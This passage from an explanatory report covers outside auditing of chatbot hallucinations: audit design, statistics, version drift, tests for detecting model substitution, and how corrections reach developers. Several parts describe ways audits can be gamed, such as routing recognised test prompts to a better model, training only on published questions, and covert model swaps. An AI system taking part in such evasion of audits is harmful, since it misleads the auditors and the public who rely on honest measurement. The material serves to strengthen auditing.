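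Suppose two experts each mark 10 of 100 answers as problematic, but only four answers are marked by both. They agree on those four and on the 84 that neither marked, or 88 percent of the answers. Chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is poor for an audit meant to identify the faulty answers. The EBU study's method describes briefings, examples and checks but gives no figure for agreement, so readers can't tell how much the results depended on who rated which answer.

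Pandey and colleagues used fixed software rules to grade answers to factual and false-premise questions. Anyone who repeats the grading gets the same verdicts, but those verdicts can be wrong. The software looked for listed phrases that decline the question or challenge its premise, so it could count a reply as a failure if the model rejected the premise in other words. On ordinary factual questions, the software required an exact match with a reference answer, apart from small differences in form, and may have rejected some correct answers.

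Auditors also need a rule for how to count refusals. The EBU study left them out of its ratings, which hardly mattered because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Excluding refusals would have mattered much more in the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a 2024 test of three chatbots on the British general election, because Gemini often declined to answer.

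### Publishing the evidence

Other people can check an audit only if they can see the questions, the answers and the reasons for each verdict. Full Fact published its questions and benchmark answers, while Pandey and colleagues released their questions, code and grading rules.

A company can't tell whether its model or the auditor made a mistake unless it can see the model's answers. The start-up Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and graded the answers with its own AI model. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in 41 percent of Claude's answers, compared with 9 percent of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. That request is fair, particularly because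 a model did the grading.

Once a whole test is public, it can end up in training data or search results. An auditor planning several rounds can therefore publish some of the questions immediately and keep the rest private until the last round.

### What the four audits found

| | EBU | Tiller and colleagues | Full Fact | Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Free ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek | Apple's on-device model, through the developer interface |
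| Answers collected | May and June 2025 | February 2025 | July to September 2026 | By August 2026 |
| Questions | 30 common news questions | 50 health questions designed to strain the models | 22 factual and civic questions, repeated daily | 110 questions with false premises, plus controls and other tests |
| Main result | Significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers | 49.6% of 250 answers problematic | Many reliable answers, but some outdated or inconsistent | Model accepted 69% of the false premises |
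| Supports a claim about | How the assistants handled those news questions | How the chatbots coped with difficult health prompts | Which answers changed from day to day | How well the model resists false premises |

The three percentages can't be used to rank the products. They come from different kinds of question, and the auditors counted different faults.

Full Fact found that none of the chatbots repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with its more sensitive civic questions. But several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

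Tiller and colleagues found that the chatbots answered best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. The overall figure weights all five subjects equally, so it would have been different if the questions had matched the mix of subjects people ask about.

Apple's model accepted false premises much more often than three other small models. Google's Gemma accepted 26 percent of them, Meta's Llama 13 percent and Mistral's Ministral 7 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Apple's model ran on a laptop and had to answer in a fixed format, while the others ran on a hosted service. But the gaps are so large that these differences seem unlikely to explain them fully.

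A user would have had little chance of spotting the errors. Apple's model reported an average confidence of almost 99 percent on factual questions, whether it was right or wrong. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using 15 visible features, such as length and hedging. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They also tested a safeguard that developers could add without access to the weights. Software asks the model the same question five times and withholds the answer if the replies disagree. On a set of 76 false premises, this cut the share that the model confidently accepted from 75 percent to 2.6 percent. But on 103 ordinary factual questions, it also cut the number of correct answers from about 44 to about 24. With the safeguard, the model answered only about 29 of those questions in total.

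### Which faults are hallucinations

The EBU study's headline figure covers several faults, only some of which are hallucinations, and an answer can have more than one fault. The last two percentages below come from adding up the study's published counts.

| Significant problem | Share of answers | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% | Yes |
| Poor sourcing | 31% | Yes if the cited source doesn't support the claim; no if the answer merely lacks a source |
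| Missing context | 14% | Not usually |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | Only if the claim is false or misreports its source |
| Opinions or loaded wording added to a broadcaster's report | 5% | Yes if the answer credits the broadcaster with something it didn't say |

The share of answers with a serious hallucination must lie between 20 and 45 percent. The published categories are too broad to narrow that range, because the study counts unsupported claims and missing sources together.

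The share of answers with any hallucination is higher. Journalists also recorded minor inaccuracies, which they thought would not materially mislead a reader. Adding these to the significant factual errors brings the share to about 48 percent, not counting claims that were true but had the wrong source.

Separating the faults also changes the ranking. Gemini ranked worst overall, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other assistants. Most of those problems came from sourcing, where 72 percent of its answers had significant problems. On general factual accuracy, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant problems, at 14 percent, compared with 16 percent for Perplexity, 18 for Copilot and 20 for ChatGPT, although it had the most trouble with quotations.

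One of Gemini's answers contained nearly every kind of fault. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information in the answer and added words to a quotation from a Radio France programme, both of which are hallucinations. It also treated the programme, which was satire, as serious reporting, and gave almost no background. The last two faults could mislead a reader even if every quotation were exact.

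Forum AI found that chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90 percent of their answers about elections. Only about 36 percent of those answers contained a factual error, so the 90 percent figure does not measure how often the chatbots got facts wrong.

The health audit's findings cover both inaccurate and incomplete information, according to BMJ Future Health's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026). An accurate answer that leaves out an important risk may therefore be labeled "problematic" without being a hallucination. The invented references that Tiller and colleagues found are hallucinations. The median completeness score for references was 40 percent, but a reference can lose points for missing details and still point to a real paper.

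Full Fact rated factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. An outdated figure presented as current is a hallucination, while a correct answer without a source fails only on transparency. If a chatbot contradicts itself on different days and the facts haven't changed, at least one answer is wrong. Pandey and colleagues' test comes closest to measuring hallucinations alone, because it counts only confident answers to questions that have no true answer. They recorded refusals separately, and Apple's model refused to summarise 18 percent of 310 harmless texts.

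### Leading questions

The researchers wrote the health audit's questions to strain the chatbots, so its result is not the share of bad answers that ordinary users receive, though it is easy to mistake for it. BMJ Group, the publisher, encouraged this mistake by leaving the purpose of the questions out of the headline of its press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the audit as a real-world test.

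According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the audit's questions were meant to resemble common health queries and misinformation found online, and researchers increasingly use such prompts as stress tests. Leading questions are a defensible choice, since someone who has read that a diet cures cancer may well ask a chatbot about it that way. But the audit doesn't show how many health questions are like that, so its questions are a challenge set, and its result doesn't measure how often chatbots answer health questions poorly in ordinary use.

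In one of the Which? questions, the testers deliberately gave the annual limit for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. This could easily happen in real use, because people often ask for advice without checking their figures.

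Leading questions can also be easier than neutral ones. The research organisation Just Facts asked four paid chatbots 100 questions each, worded to encourage political falsehoods. The chatbots answered 73 to 94 percent correctly, depending on the chatbot and on whether the falsehood appealed to the left or the right. The organisation warned that such precise questions might have given the chatbots "clear road maps" to the right answers, according to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują*, a Polish news report. The chatbots did much worse at citing sources, since 104 of the 419 they cited were web pages that didn't exist and another 77 didn't support the claim.

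Auditors can measure the effect of wording by asking a neutral and a leading version of each question. For the ISA limit, the neutral version might be "How much can I put into an ISA this year?" If the chatbot answers that correctly but accepts the false £25,000 figure in the leading version, it is deferring to the user. If it gets both wrong, it probably lacks the correct limit or has misread a source.

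The EBU study's questions were not adversarial, but the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's news was unusual. Few people would type "Use NPR sources where possible" before asking why the United States bombed Yemen. According to the study, the assistants still used other sources, and journalists didn't penalise them for it. But the instruction might have led an assistant to credit a broadcaster with claims it hadn't made. Running some questions without the instruction would have shown whether it did.

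### Outdated models

Tiller and colleagues collected the chatbots' answers 14 months before publication. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* notes that developers keep changing their chatbots, so later studies may get different results. The EBU study appeared about five months after its tests began, but by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 in the free ChatGPT. Gemini's free version still used 2.5 Flash.

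The EBU study acknowledges that updates may have improved the assistants, but says the free versions had changed less than the paid ones. This is a good defence of testing the free versions, but it doesn't show that the results still held for ChatGPT in October. The study also argues that auditors need faster methods and more frequent tests.

The BBC's two rounds give some evidence of improvement. In answers collected by the BBC, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in mid-2025. The first round used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones, which would tend to hide an improvement. But the organisers chose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants, and this would tend to exaggerate any improvement. The share with significant accuracy problems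 fell less, from 31 to 25 percent, and ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on that measure.

Newer health audits suggest some of the old faults remain. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on 11 questions about a wrist injury. Four answers from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that ChatGPT-5.2 invented 18 to 50 percent of its references, depending on the question. Neither audit repeated Tiller and colleagues' questions, so the results don't show how much chatbots have improved since February 2025.

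To find that out, someone would have to ask the same questions again and rate the answers by the same rules. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, but no further round appears to have followed by November 2026. Full Fact published its first report within weeks of collecting the last answers and plans to publish more over the following year. Pandey and colleagues published their questions and code, so anyone can repeat their test on a later version of Apple's model.

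## What outsiders cannot establish without access

An outside auditor can prove that a chatbot gave a false answer and, with enough questions, estimate how often it fails on questions of that kind. Other things the public may want to know depend on records that normally only the developer has.

| Question | What an outsider can do | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How common are errors in ordinary use? | Measure error rates on chosen questions | A random sample of real conversations |
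| What caused an error? | Reword the question and read the cited pages | Logs, retrieval records and sometimes the weights |
| Which version gave the answer? | Record the date and the displayed name, and test for changes | A dated record of changes to the product |
| Does a fix cover more than the published questions? | Ask new questions | The training data and filter rules behind the fix, and both versions of the model |

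### Prevalence

An outsider can measure a model's error rate on each subject, but not each subject's share of the traffic. In the earlier example, the model's error rate was 2 percent on everyday subjects and 12 percent on medicine and law. Its overall rate would be 2.5 percent if medicine and law made up 5 percent of the traffic, and 5 percent if they made up 30 percent. The outsider can't find out which is right by asking the model more questions.

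The developer could publish the share of conversations on each subject without releasing any conversations. That would help, but the auditor's questions on each subject would also have to be about as hard as the ones users ask. A random sample of real conversations would show both the mix of subjects and the difficulty of the questions. The auditor couldn't learn either from the model's weights, because they don't show what users ask.

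### Cause

When a chatbot wrongly says that a museum is free on Sundays, an outsider can read the pages it cites but not any others it retrieved. The outsider also can't see the system prompt or find out which model handled the question. Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that someone with only black-box access can't study a product's filters separately from the rest of the system.

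Pandey and colleagues could not fully determine why Apple's model refused to summarise harmless texts. When they switched on a more permissive setting that Apple offers developers, the refusal rate barely moved, from 18.8 to 18.4 percent. The setting was therefore not the problem, but they could not tell whether the model or a separate filter was refusing. Apple's interface also does not expose the probabilities the model assigns to its words, so the researchers could not measure the confidence it computed and could study only the confidence it stated.

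Retrieval records would show whether the museum error came from a page that was wrong or one the chatbot misread. Logs would show the system prompt and the model used. An auditor with the weights could run the model on its own and see whether it still made the error. Asking the chatbot to explain the error is no substitute for this access, since Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations tended not to match how they had reached their answers.

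### Version

OpenAI's August 2026 system card shows that an auditor can learn little about a model's behavior from its name. Its safety tables list three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. In the test of long conversations about self-harm, 83.9 percent of the original's responses were acceptable, compared with 85.2 percent after the May update and 96.7 percent after the June update. GPT-5.3 Instant had scored 81.6 percent, so the June update changed the score far more than the move from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 had.

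These scores measure safety rather than factual accuracy, but hallucination auditors face the same problem. An answer labelled only "GPT-5.5 Instant" could come from any of the three versions. The answer's date helps narrow down the version if the auditor knows when each update reached users.

One name can also cover two models on the same day. On 6 August, OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in ChatGPT Work and its programming tool Codex. Someone who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" in Codex that week tested a different model from someone who used ChatGPT. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans also got a slider that sets how much effort the model puts into an answer, so two subscribers could be testing the August version at different effort settings.

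A public change record would solve most of this if it covered the system prompt, search tools and settings as well as the model. But it would not list changes the company hadn't noticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. To know whether the faults affected a particular answer, an auditor would have needed Anthropic's server log for that request.

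### Testing whether two services run the same model

Without a change record, outsiders can look for differences in a model's answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of such changes, compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) objects that this takes thousands of queries. It also argues that the study did not test whether a supposedly fixed model had changed, because the versions were openly presented as different.

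*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) criticises the measures used in studies of this kind. Short-answer benchmarks cover few of the things people use chatbots for. Testers also usually make the model choose its most likely words, which can hide changes in the other answers it could give.

Their own method compares whole collections of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to two services, or to one service and a copy of the model run from published weights, and collects several answers to each prompt. Software counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character or word. It then calculates:

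distance = average matches within the first set + average matches within the second set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose two answers from the first service match in 20 positions on average, two from the second match in 22, and a pair with one answer from each service matches in 15. The distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. If both services ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 12, the software shuffles all the answers into two random sets many times and counts how often the sets are at least that far apart.

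A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on models they had altered, for example by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4 percent. The test was much worse at detecting the mildest form of quantization.

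In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

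A different model isn't necessarily less accurate. On a programming test, the difference between two services' outputs explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. An auditor who detects a change still has to fact-check the model's answers to find out whether it hallucinates more often.

The method also assumes that both services use the same settings, but honest companies vary the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, simulates a provider that secretly answers 10 percent of requests with a cheaper model. It sets the alarm threshold high enough to avoid accusing honest providers with unusual settings. With 200 requests per test, its adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues never detected the substitution.

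The 2025 paper *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* introduced a successor, which didn't either. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, as *DiFR* (2025) describes. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among the others by how likely its words are under the trusted copy. If the service runs the same model, every rank should be equally likely.

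TokenRhythm's test caught the 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an older version of the same Qwen model, it never caught the substitution. The company compared its test with rival tests that it had adapted itself, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

Both of these newer tests need a full copy of the model the provider claims to be running, so outsiders can't use them to check ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose weights are private. Asking the chatbot which model it is doesn't work well either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that models usually gave only their family name, and that a system prompt could make them give a different one.

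An auditor can use Gao and colleagues' method without the weights by comparing two services with each other, or one service's answers with its earlier ones. But ChatGPT and Codex have different purposes and probably different system prompts. If an outsider had compared GPT-5.6 Sol in the two products and found a difference, the test could not have shown whether the model or its instructions caused it. OpenAI answered that question in one sentence of its system card.

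### Watching one service for changes

Comparing a service with its own earlier outputs avoids some of these problems, and the cheapest method needs only one word per answer. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its most likely first words. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers compared averages from before and after each point in time. Monitoring one service this way would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

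Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. None were on the 19 services run by OpenAI, and 34 affected models with published weights. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, report the probabilities the method needs.

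The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues describes a way to detect changes to a model without needing its probabilities. At the lowest temperature, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, two first words are almost equally likely, so the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can make one of them clearly more likely. If a model that used to alternate between "Yes" and "Sure" now always begins with "Yes", something has probably changed.

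The researchers watched 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first word the model produced.

These methods are useful for detecting that a model has changed. If one detects a change halfway through an audit, the auditor can treat the answers from before and after as coming from different versions. But the methods work on developer APIs, and consumer apps don't usually let people set the temperature or see word probabilities. A steady result from the API also wouldn't show that the app had stayed the same.

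### Whether a fix is general

Suppose an auditor publishes 22 questions that a chatbot got wrong, and a month later it gets them all right. The developer may have improved the model, trained it on those questions or added a filter for them. Or the chatbot may have found the auditor's report through web search.

An auditor can show that a fix is too narrow by finding new questions that the model still answers wrongly. Correct answers to 50 new questions show only that the fix reaches those 50, because the model could still fail on questions the auditor hasn't asked.

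Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. Cai and colleagues describe a more deliberate attack, in which a provider recognises known test prompts and sends them to a better model. They present this as a possibility and do not report catching a company doing it. Auditors can make this attack harder by keeping some questions private and writing them to look like ordinary traffic.

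Casper and colleagues say auditors benefit from seeing the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after a fix to judge it properly. If the data contained only the published questions, the auditor would have reason to suspect memorisation. The auditor could check the filter rules to see whether the developer had blocked certain phrases. With both sets of weights, the auditor could turn off web search and ask the old and new models the same fresh questions.

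### How many questions an audit needs

Even where outsiders need no special access, they often ask too few questions to detect an improvement. If the old version's error rate is *p*₁ and the new version's is *p*₂, the number of independent answers needed from each version is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power. To detect a fall from 10 to 8 percent, *n* is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 answers from each version. The EBU study had 2,709 rated answers, fewer than 700 for each assistant.

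Asking both versions the same questions can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. If the new version changes 3 percent of answers from wrong to right and 1 percent from right to wrong, about 780 questions are enough. If the company has withdrawn the old version, an outsider can do this only with saved answers from it. The auditor also has to drop questions whose correct answers have changed.

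Small audits can still reveal large differences. Pandey and colleagues tested only 110 false premises, so their figure of 69 percent for Apple's model has a 95 percent confidence interval from 60.0 to 77.3 percent. That interval is narrow enough to show that Apple's model did worse than Gemma, but too wide to detect an improvement of a few percentage points in its next version.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of accuracy. A chatbot with a true error rate of 13 percent has nearly a 5 percent chance of answering 22 independent questions without a mistake. An auditor who sees no errors in 22 answers can therefore rule out rates much above 13 percent, but not a rate of 5 or 10 percent.

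Repeating the 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, but not 1,540 independent ones. A chatbot that has learned the wrong allowance for asylum seekers will probably get that question wrong on most days, and the repeated errors reveal nothing about its knowledge of football. Statisticians estimate the effective number of answers with this formula:

effective number = total answers / [1 + (repeats − 1) × ρ]

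Here ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question. If the chatbot always repeats its first result, ρ is 1 and the 1,540 answers give only as much information as 22 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they give as much as about 43, and no amount of repetition would raise that above 44. Adding questions on new subjects helps much more. Answers to different questions can also be correlated, for instance if the chatbot bases several of them on the same outdated web page.

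### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits require more than the ability to prompt a model and read its answers. They distinguish "white-box" access, which includes the weights and the ability to fine-tune the model, from "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's test results.

There are far too many possible prompts to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they can miss rare failures, and their choice of prompts can bias the results. If a prompt triggers a failure, they know the model has a fault, but passing any finite number of tests doesn't prove that it has none. Examining the model's internal workings could provide a different kind of evidence.

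Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests could show only that it didn't do so in the conversations tried. If a classifier could not detect the user's politics in the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence that the model wouldn't adapt its answers to them. A similar test might show whether a model that accepts a user's false premise represents the premise as false internally. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are imperfect.

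They also argue that black-box results do little to help developers fix a model. With only those results, developers' main option is to train on the failed prompts, which may leave the underlying fault in place.

The case for white-box access is convincing for diagnosing errors and judging fixes. It is weaker for finding hallucinations, because auditors can't use the weights to check facts about the world, such as what a museum charges this month. Much of the evidence for white-box access concerns hidden dangerous abilities and attacks on safeguards. For most questions about hallucinations, the developer's logs and records would probably be more useful than the weights.

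*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs. It lets auditors test the actual system, works the same way regardless of the system's internals, and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong because the API may differ from the app and the company may change either one after the audit. However, outsiders who test the public app do see what users see.

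Developers' own tests often don't cover the finished product. OpenAI ran the August card's tests for disallowed content without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, to measure the model itself. Apple's published results leave out the version that other companies can use. In both cases, an outsider testing the product could learn something that the developer's figures don't show.

Outsiders also choose their own questions, including ones that embarrass the developer. A developer can attach conditions to special access or withdraw it, but an auditor with an ordinary account can begin without the developer's goodwill. Special access would be most valuable as an addition to this independent testing, but it would not be worth giving up control of the questions to get it.

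### Rules, cost and delay

The company's terms of service limit how independent an outside auditor can be. They can forbid automated questioning or attempts to get around safeguards, and the company can suspend an account that breaks them. An auditor who sends hundreds of leading questions may look like someone abusing the service. Losing the account partway through a series of daily tests would leave a gap that might be impossible to fill later, because the old version of the model may no longer be available.

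A company can also make a method unusable without banning anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens (words or parts of words) from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. That blocked Chauvin and colleagues' one-token test. They don't claim that OpenAI meant to stop audits. Companies can have legitimate reasons for such limits, since researchers have used detailed probability data to extract confidential information about models.

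Sending questions to a model is usually cheap. TokenRhythm collected almost 144,000 answers for about $30. Larger models and longer tests cost more. One project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Checking the answers takes far longer than collecting them. At ten minutes per answer, checking 3,200 answers from each of two versions would take more than 1,000 hours. An automated grader would reduce the work, but people would still have to check a sample of its grades for each version. A newsroom or small charity may therefore have to settle for a test that can detect only large changes.

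A model may change before an audit of it is published. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, updated it twice and replaced it in ChatGPT on 6 August. The EBU study was published five months after it began. An audit of GPT-5.5 Instant that began on launch day and took as long would have appeared after all three changes. A model can also change during a long test. Full Fact asked its questions from July to September, so its ChatGPT answers came from at least two models if it used the app's default.

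Auditors could publish sooner by collecting fewer answers or skipping the second rating, but the results would be less reliable. They also need to give the company time to examine the errors and reply.

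## How outside findings reach developers

Someone who finds a false claim in a chatbot's answer can press the report button, write to the company, publish the finding, or go to a regulator or a court. Most of these routes don't require the company to act. If the chatbot searches the web and finds a published correction, its answer may change even if the company does nothing.

| Route | What it can compel | Main limit |
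|---|---|---|
| Report button | Nothing | The user seldom learns what happened to the report |
| Direct contact | Nothing | The company decides whether to reply |
| Publication and press | Nothing, although bad publicity adds pressure | The company may fix only the published examples |
| Data protection complaint | In the EU, a reply from the company; the regulator can order a correction and impose a fine | Covers personal data only |
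| Lawsuit | Compensation, or an order to stop repeating a statement | Slow and costly, and usually needs a person or business that the statement harmed |
| Correction found by web search | Nothing | Works only if the chatbot finds the page and uses it properly |

### A model for repeat audits

Companies update their products often, so an improvement that follows an audit may not be a result of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined this problem in a follow-up to an earlier audit, Gender Shades. Gender Shades had tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

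All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini tested these on the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
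| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved most on the group it had highlighted, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, still did badly. The audit therefore probably influenced the repairs. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. Because the second audit reused the same photographs, it also doesn't show whether the new versions would do as well on different faces.

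To check whether publishing an audit leads companies to reduce hallucinations, an auditor can test several chatbots, publish the results for only some of them, and then test them all again, keeping some questions private throughout. If the chatbots with published results improve more than the others, including on the private questions, publication is a plausible cause. A company's statement that it changed its chatbot because of the audit would be more direct evidence.

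### Reports and direct contact

Some developers use reports made inside a product in their tests. OpenAI, for example, checks whether new models repeat errors that users flagged. But a user who reports a wrong date can't tell whether OpenAI added that conversation to a test, and a later correct answer could have another cause.

Reporting errors to the company can reveal causes that outsiders could not find alone. Full Fact told Google about false AI Overviews that appeared alongside image searches. According to The Independent, Google said it could reproduce some of the errors and traced them to its visual search results. The search had found web pages and social media posts that paired a matching picture with false information, and the overviews had drawn on them.

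If Google is right that the fault lay outside the overviews, the search system needs fixing, and retraining the model might achieve little. But readers still saw a false summary, wherever the fault lay. Reproducing an error is only the first step towards fixing it.

xAI had not replied by the time Full Fact published an article about Grok and a fire in Glasgow. Grok had claimed that footage of the fire showed Tel Aviv. Full Fact matched the scene to a street near Glasgow Central Station, and Grok later produced an apology and accepted that it had misidentified the video. An apology of this kind is not evidence of a repair. It shows that the model gave a different answer once someone had disputed the first one, and the next user could still get the original error.

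A complaint from a large news organisation may get more attention. In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple that an AI summary of its news alerts had falsely told iPhone users that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Apple responded to the complaints by promising clearer labels for the summaries, and in January 2025 it suspended the summaries for news apps. The labels would have warned readers without making the summaries more accurate. The suspension stopped the errors but also removed the accurate summaries.

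The EBU and BBC have asked technology companies to enter a formal dialogue with news organisations about standards for accuracy and transparency, but the companies can decline. Funding can also complicate relationships between auditors and developers. Google used to fund the charity Full Fact, and when it stopped, Full Fact linked the decision to pressure on American technology companies to please the US government. Readers might suspect Full Fact of being too lenient with Google while it received the funding, or too harsh afterwards. Full Fact published the questions and benchmark answers for its later test, so readers can at least check whether it judged Google by the same standard as its competitors.

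### Corrections that chatbots find through search

Full Fact's before-and-after trial is the clearest test of whether publishing a correction changes chatbots' answers. In five months, Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors in answers about fake images and false claims. The reporters asked only about claims they were preparing to debunk, so the count comes from a challenge set.

The Ryanair case was the most complete success, because every chatbot that had called the picture real changed its answer after Full Fact published its fact check, *Fake image of Ryanair plane*. The article explained that the broken window did not match genuine photographs of the damage, so a chatbot that found the page would have had both a verdict and a reason for it.

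The Mamdani case shows that a model may still make errors after finding a correction. Videos imitating the voice of a Sky News editor claimed that Keir Starmer had banned Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from Britain after a quarrel. Grok stopped repeating the false quotation but then answered that Mamdani was not mayor. Full Fact's fact check calls him the mayor, so if Grok used the article, it either misread that part or failed to use it.

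Many of the improved answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the articles contributed. A model can add a citation to an answer it would have given anyway. Other news sites may have exposed the same fake between the two tests, and a chatbot that answers inconsistently can improve by chance.

Blocking the article would test its effect more directly. The auditor could use an API that can exclude sites from search, then ask the question ten times with Full Fact's site included and ten times without it. If the false answer returned only when the site was excluded, the article would almost certainly be the reason for the correction.

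Alternatively, Full Fact could delay a random half of its finished fact checks by a day. Suppose each half includes 20 wrong answers. A day later, 12 have become correct where Full Fact published, and five have become correct where it waited. Since about five would have improved without the fact check, publication probably accounts for about seven of the 12 corrections. The delay would leave harmful claims unanswered for an extra day.

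The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also supports the idea that good evidence helps. Researchers from Stanford and other institutions tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already checked. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models struggled, but could do better when given curated evidence. However, choosing the evidence for a model is easier than relying on its search tool to find the right page on the open web.

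A study of ChatGPT's search feature, reported by The Decoder, concluded that publishers could not ensure that it showed their content correctly, even if they had a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was working with partners to make citations more accurate. A fact-checker can write a clear correction, but only the company can change how its search tool ranks pages or how the model uses them. TRT Haber reported that Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, has asked AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources whenever a fact may have changed.

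### Press coverage and Google's health summaries

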